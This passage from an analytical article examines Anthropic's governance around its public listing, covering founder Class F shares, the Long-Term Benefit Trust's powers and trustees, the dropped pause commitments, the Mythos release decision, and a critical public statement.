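Control also becomes more concentrated as founders leave. When five remain in Founder LLC, three can decide its vote, and when three remain, two can. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the last three, the siblings could cast 50.1 percent of the votes without the third founder's agreement. They would still choose only three of the seven directors, so the trust matters more as the founding group shrinks. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

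### What nobody outside could read

In October 2026 the trust agreement was still unpublished, and the trust does not have to file public reports. loops also pointed to a separate voting agreement that the trust had apparently joined. That agreement might restrict which directors the trustees can elect, or it might only repeat rules that are already public.

The missing terms matter most for enforcement. Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Customers and members of the public have no similar right. If the trustees neglected safety, only the company they oversee and these stockholders could sue them, and the stockholders might approve of the neglect.

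Anthropic has a fair reason to keep some details private, such as the tests that would lead it to notify the trust of a security problem. That reason does not apply to the size of the vote needed to remove the trustees. Investors and the public need that figure to judge how durable the trust is, and a rival would gain nothing from it.

### The founders as stewards

Anthropic's prospectus calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as KSL reports. They know the technology and wrote the company's first safety policies. Unlike Anthropic's earlier private investors, public investors were not chosen by the company and can sell within a day if a delay hurts the share price. Founders with a secure majority need not worry that those investors will elect three hostile directors.

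The design limits the founders more than SpaceX's charter limits Musk. They cannot choose a majority of the board, no founder can use the Class F share alone, and the share ends after most of them leave. They also adopted the arrangement before selling shares to the public, so buyers could factor it into the price they paid.

Class F adds less protection for the mission than the founders' description suggests, because the trust could already elect most of the board. Public shareholders could not have replaced the directors the trust elects, nor could they have amended the charter without those directors' approval. The founders' share mainly prevents outsiders from winning the other three seats and, if the 85 percent is a share of the general vote, from removing the trust. In that case, the founders are the only group whose consent is needed to remove the trust, so their share protects it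 against investors, but not against the founders and a large body of investors acting together.

The company's best examples of stewardship also come from before the founders had a controlling vote. In the spring of 2026, according to the founders' letter in the prospectus, Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had good enough safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Dario Amodei also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude a few months before the first reports of the new share. The founders might have found these decisions harder with public shareholders, but nobody has tested that.

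### Doubts about the trustees

Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thought could either preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. It may do both, because people who share the founders' outlook are likely to understand the mission but may be slow to notice when the founders depart from it.

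Mowshowitz thinks the trustees' expertise makes the LTBT look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees are meant to have, but the four current trustees made their names in global health, national security, economics and physics. Paul Christiano, now a director of OpenAI's foundation, was one of Anthropic's original trustees but left in 2024.

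The current trustees still bring useful experience. Bernanke has made unpopular decisions under extreme pressure, and Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. People like these may be better at standing up to a chief executive than a specialist who hopes to work in the industry again. But they would need their own technical advisers, especially if they had to decide within days whether a model was dangerous.

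Fortune (2026) described *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there. By the magazine's count, only three for-profit companies have ever installed mission guardians who can override investors. One failed badly, another had already been through a crisis, and the third was Anthropic. The count excludes the foundations that have controlled Danish companies for generations, perhaps because they are owners as well as guardians. The two earlier cases are too few to give a failure rate, but in both the guardians lost to people who had more practical control over the business.

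### What the trustees did when it mattered

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied safety tests to the capabilities of its models. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The 2024 version required the board to consult the trust before approving changes. The trustees should therefore have had a chance to object, but there is no public record of what they advised. Their appointees did not yet hold a majority of the board.

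Anthropic argues that one careful developer achieves little by stopping alone, because less careful rivals will carry on. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. This position is reasonable if Anthropic's presence at the front makes the whole industry safer. But it also removed the commitment that trustees could have enforced most easily, because outsiders can see when a company breaks a rule to stop after a failed test. Basing the decision on what competitors might do leaves much more to management's judgment.

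No known investor vote forced Anthropic to make the change. The pressure came from competition, as it did at DeepMind after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a founders' controlling share does not protect against competition. If the founders decide that a safety commitment is too burdensome, only the trust's directors have the votes to keep it.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model in the spring is better evidence of caution. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, and Gadinis credits it with explaining the decision clearly. By November the company was offering its newest version to the general public as Claude Fable, with strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos itself.

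The decision also had a commercial side. Anthropic's biggest customers include banks and insurers, and Gadinis describes its business as relying on trust and predictability. A model that helped criminals break into those customers' systems could have cost far more than the delay. The founders' and shareholders' interests may therefore have coincided, though this does not make the caution insincere. Again, no public account credits the trustees with the decision. They may have pressed for it, approved of it or heard about it afterwards.

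The trust's directors probably had the most influence over the creation of Class F. The board had to approve that charter amendment, and in early October the trust's directors still held half the occupied seats. Dario Amodei could not have broken a tie if he had a conflict of interest, and he seems to have had one, because the amendment gave him and his sister a share of voting control. If the board voted before anyone filled the empty seat, the trust's three directors could have blocked the founders' share by all voting against it.

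They evidently did not. The trust's directors may have judged that founder control would help the mission, or obtained changes in return, such as the rule that ends Class F when too few founders remain. They may also have deferred to the people who had built the company. Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the directors' reasons, since this was the only known time they had to decide how much power the founders should have.

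### The statement before the listing

The Next Web reported that on November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The nonprofit had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

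The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cited the dropped commitments to pause. Anthropic's prospectus supports much of the charge's factual content. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, and the document says the company will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

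In the same document, the founders argue in their defence that they held back Mythos at a real cost, and that slowing down further would work only if their competitors did too. Someone who believes that self-improving AI is dangerous and that others are about to build it could sincerely decide to build it first. But the same reasoning would justify almost any release as long as a less careful rival existed, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether a company is acting for safety or for competitive advantage.

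The signers' range of views makes the statement broad but harder to act on. Some want AI development to stop, while others object mainly to what they see as hypocrisy, and they would not agree on what a safe AI company should do instead. Their complaint about the pause commitments does not depend on such agreement. The trustees could answer it by saying which danger signs would lead them to replace the directors, and whether a competitor's progress would change their minds.
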